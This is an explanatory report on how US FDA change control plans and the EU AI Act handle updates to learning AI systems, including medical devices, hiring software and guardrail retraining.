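Makers of medical devices in the United States can get approval for some updates in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how this works for devices whose software uses AI. The manufacturer submits a plan for changes along with the device. It can then make those changes without a new application for each one, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

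Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of the plan: the planned changes, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, the plan for a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the program still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test images. That plan would not cover training the program to flag tumours as well.

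The guidance isn't binding, but the plans have a basis in law. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that an approved device must also remain safe and effective after the change. Following the plan is therefore not enough if an update turns out to be harmful.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues see certified regions as a way to show in advance that such updates are safe. A manufacturer can also plan to test each update, which is much easier than certification for a large network. There is little experience with either method. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most manufacturers of devices with AI had no such plan in research covering 2023 to 2025. The FDA wants to extend the use of these plans, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists final guidance on them for medical devices in general among the agency's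 priorities for 2026.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act's full text, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), defines a substantial modification as a change that wasn't foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes from learning are exempt if the provider planned them and described them in the technical documentation.

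How much this limits a learning system depends on what the provider writes in that documentation. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the European think tank CERRE, says providers have a strategic choice in how broadly they define the first assessment. In its example, a company regularly retrains its hiring software on the past year's applications, which may slightly change how the software treats different groups. A broad plan could cover this, while a narrow one might force the company to repeat the assessment. CERRE adds that changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, but the Act sets no numerical limit on the size of a change. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines.

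An approved change can also cause problems in other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update makes the first program more accurate and follows its plan exactly. But the second program's alarms are still set for the old estimates, so it may miss patients who are getting worse.

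Updates to an external constraint can count as well. CERRE includes reconfigured filters and replaced guardrails among the changes that may affect compliance. A developer who regularly retrains a guard model to keep up with new attacks therefore has reason to include those updates in the plan.

Providers of high-risk systems don't have to follow these rules yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the main requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It may be hard to tell when gradual learning amounts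 to such a change, because an older system has no initial assessment to compare it with.

The same problem affects many of the systems that change most often. A general-purpose chatbot or coding assistant usually isn't a high-risk system, so it has no conformity assessment and no approved update plan. The Act exempts research and testing before a release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE finds it unclear whether trying a new version on some of a product's users counts as real-world testing. Cursor, for example, learns from live users of each version, so its testing and release are largely the same step.
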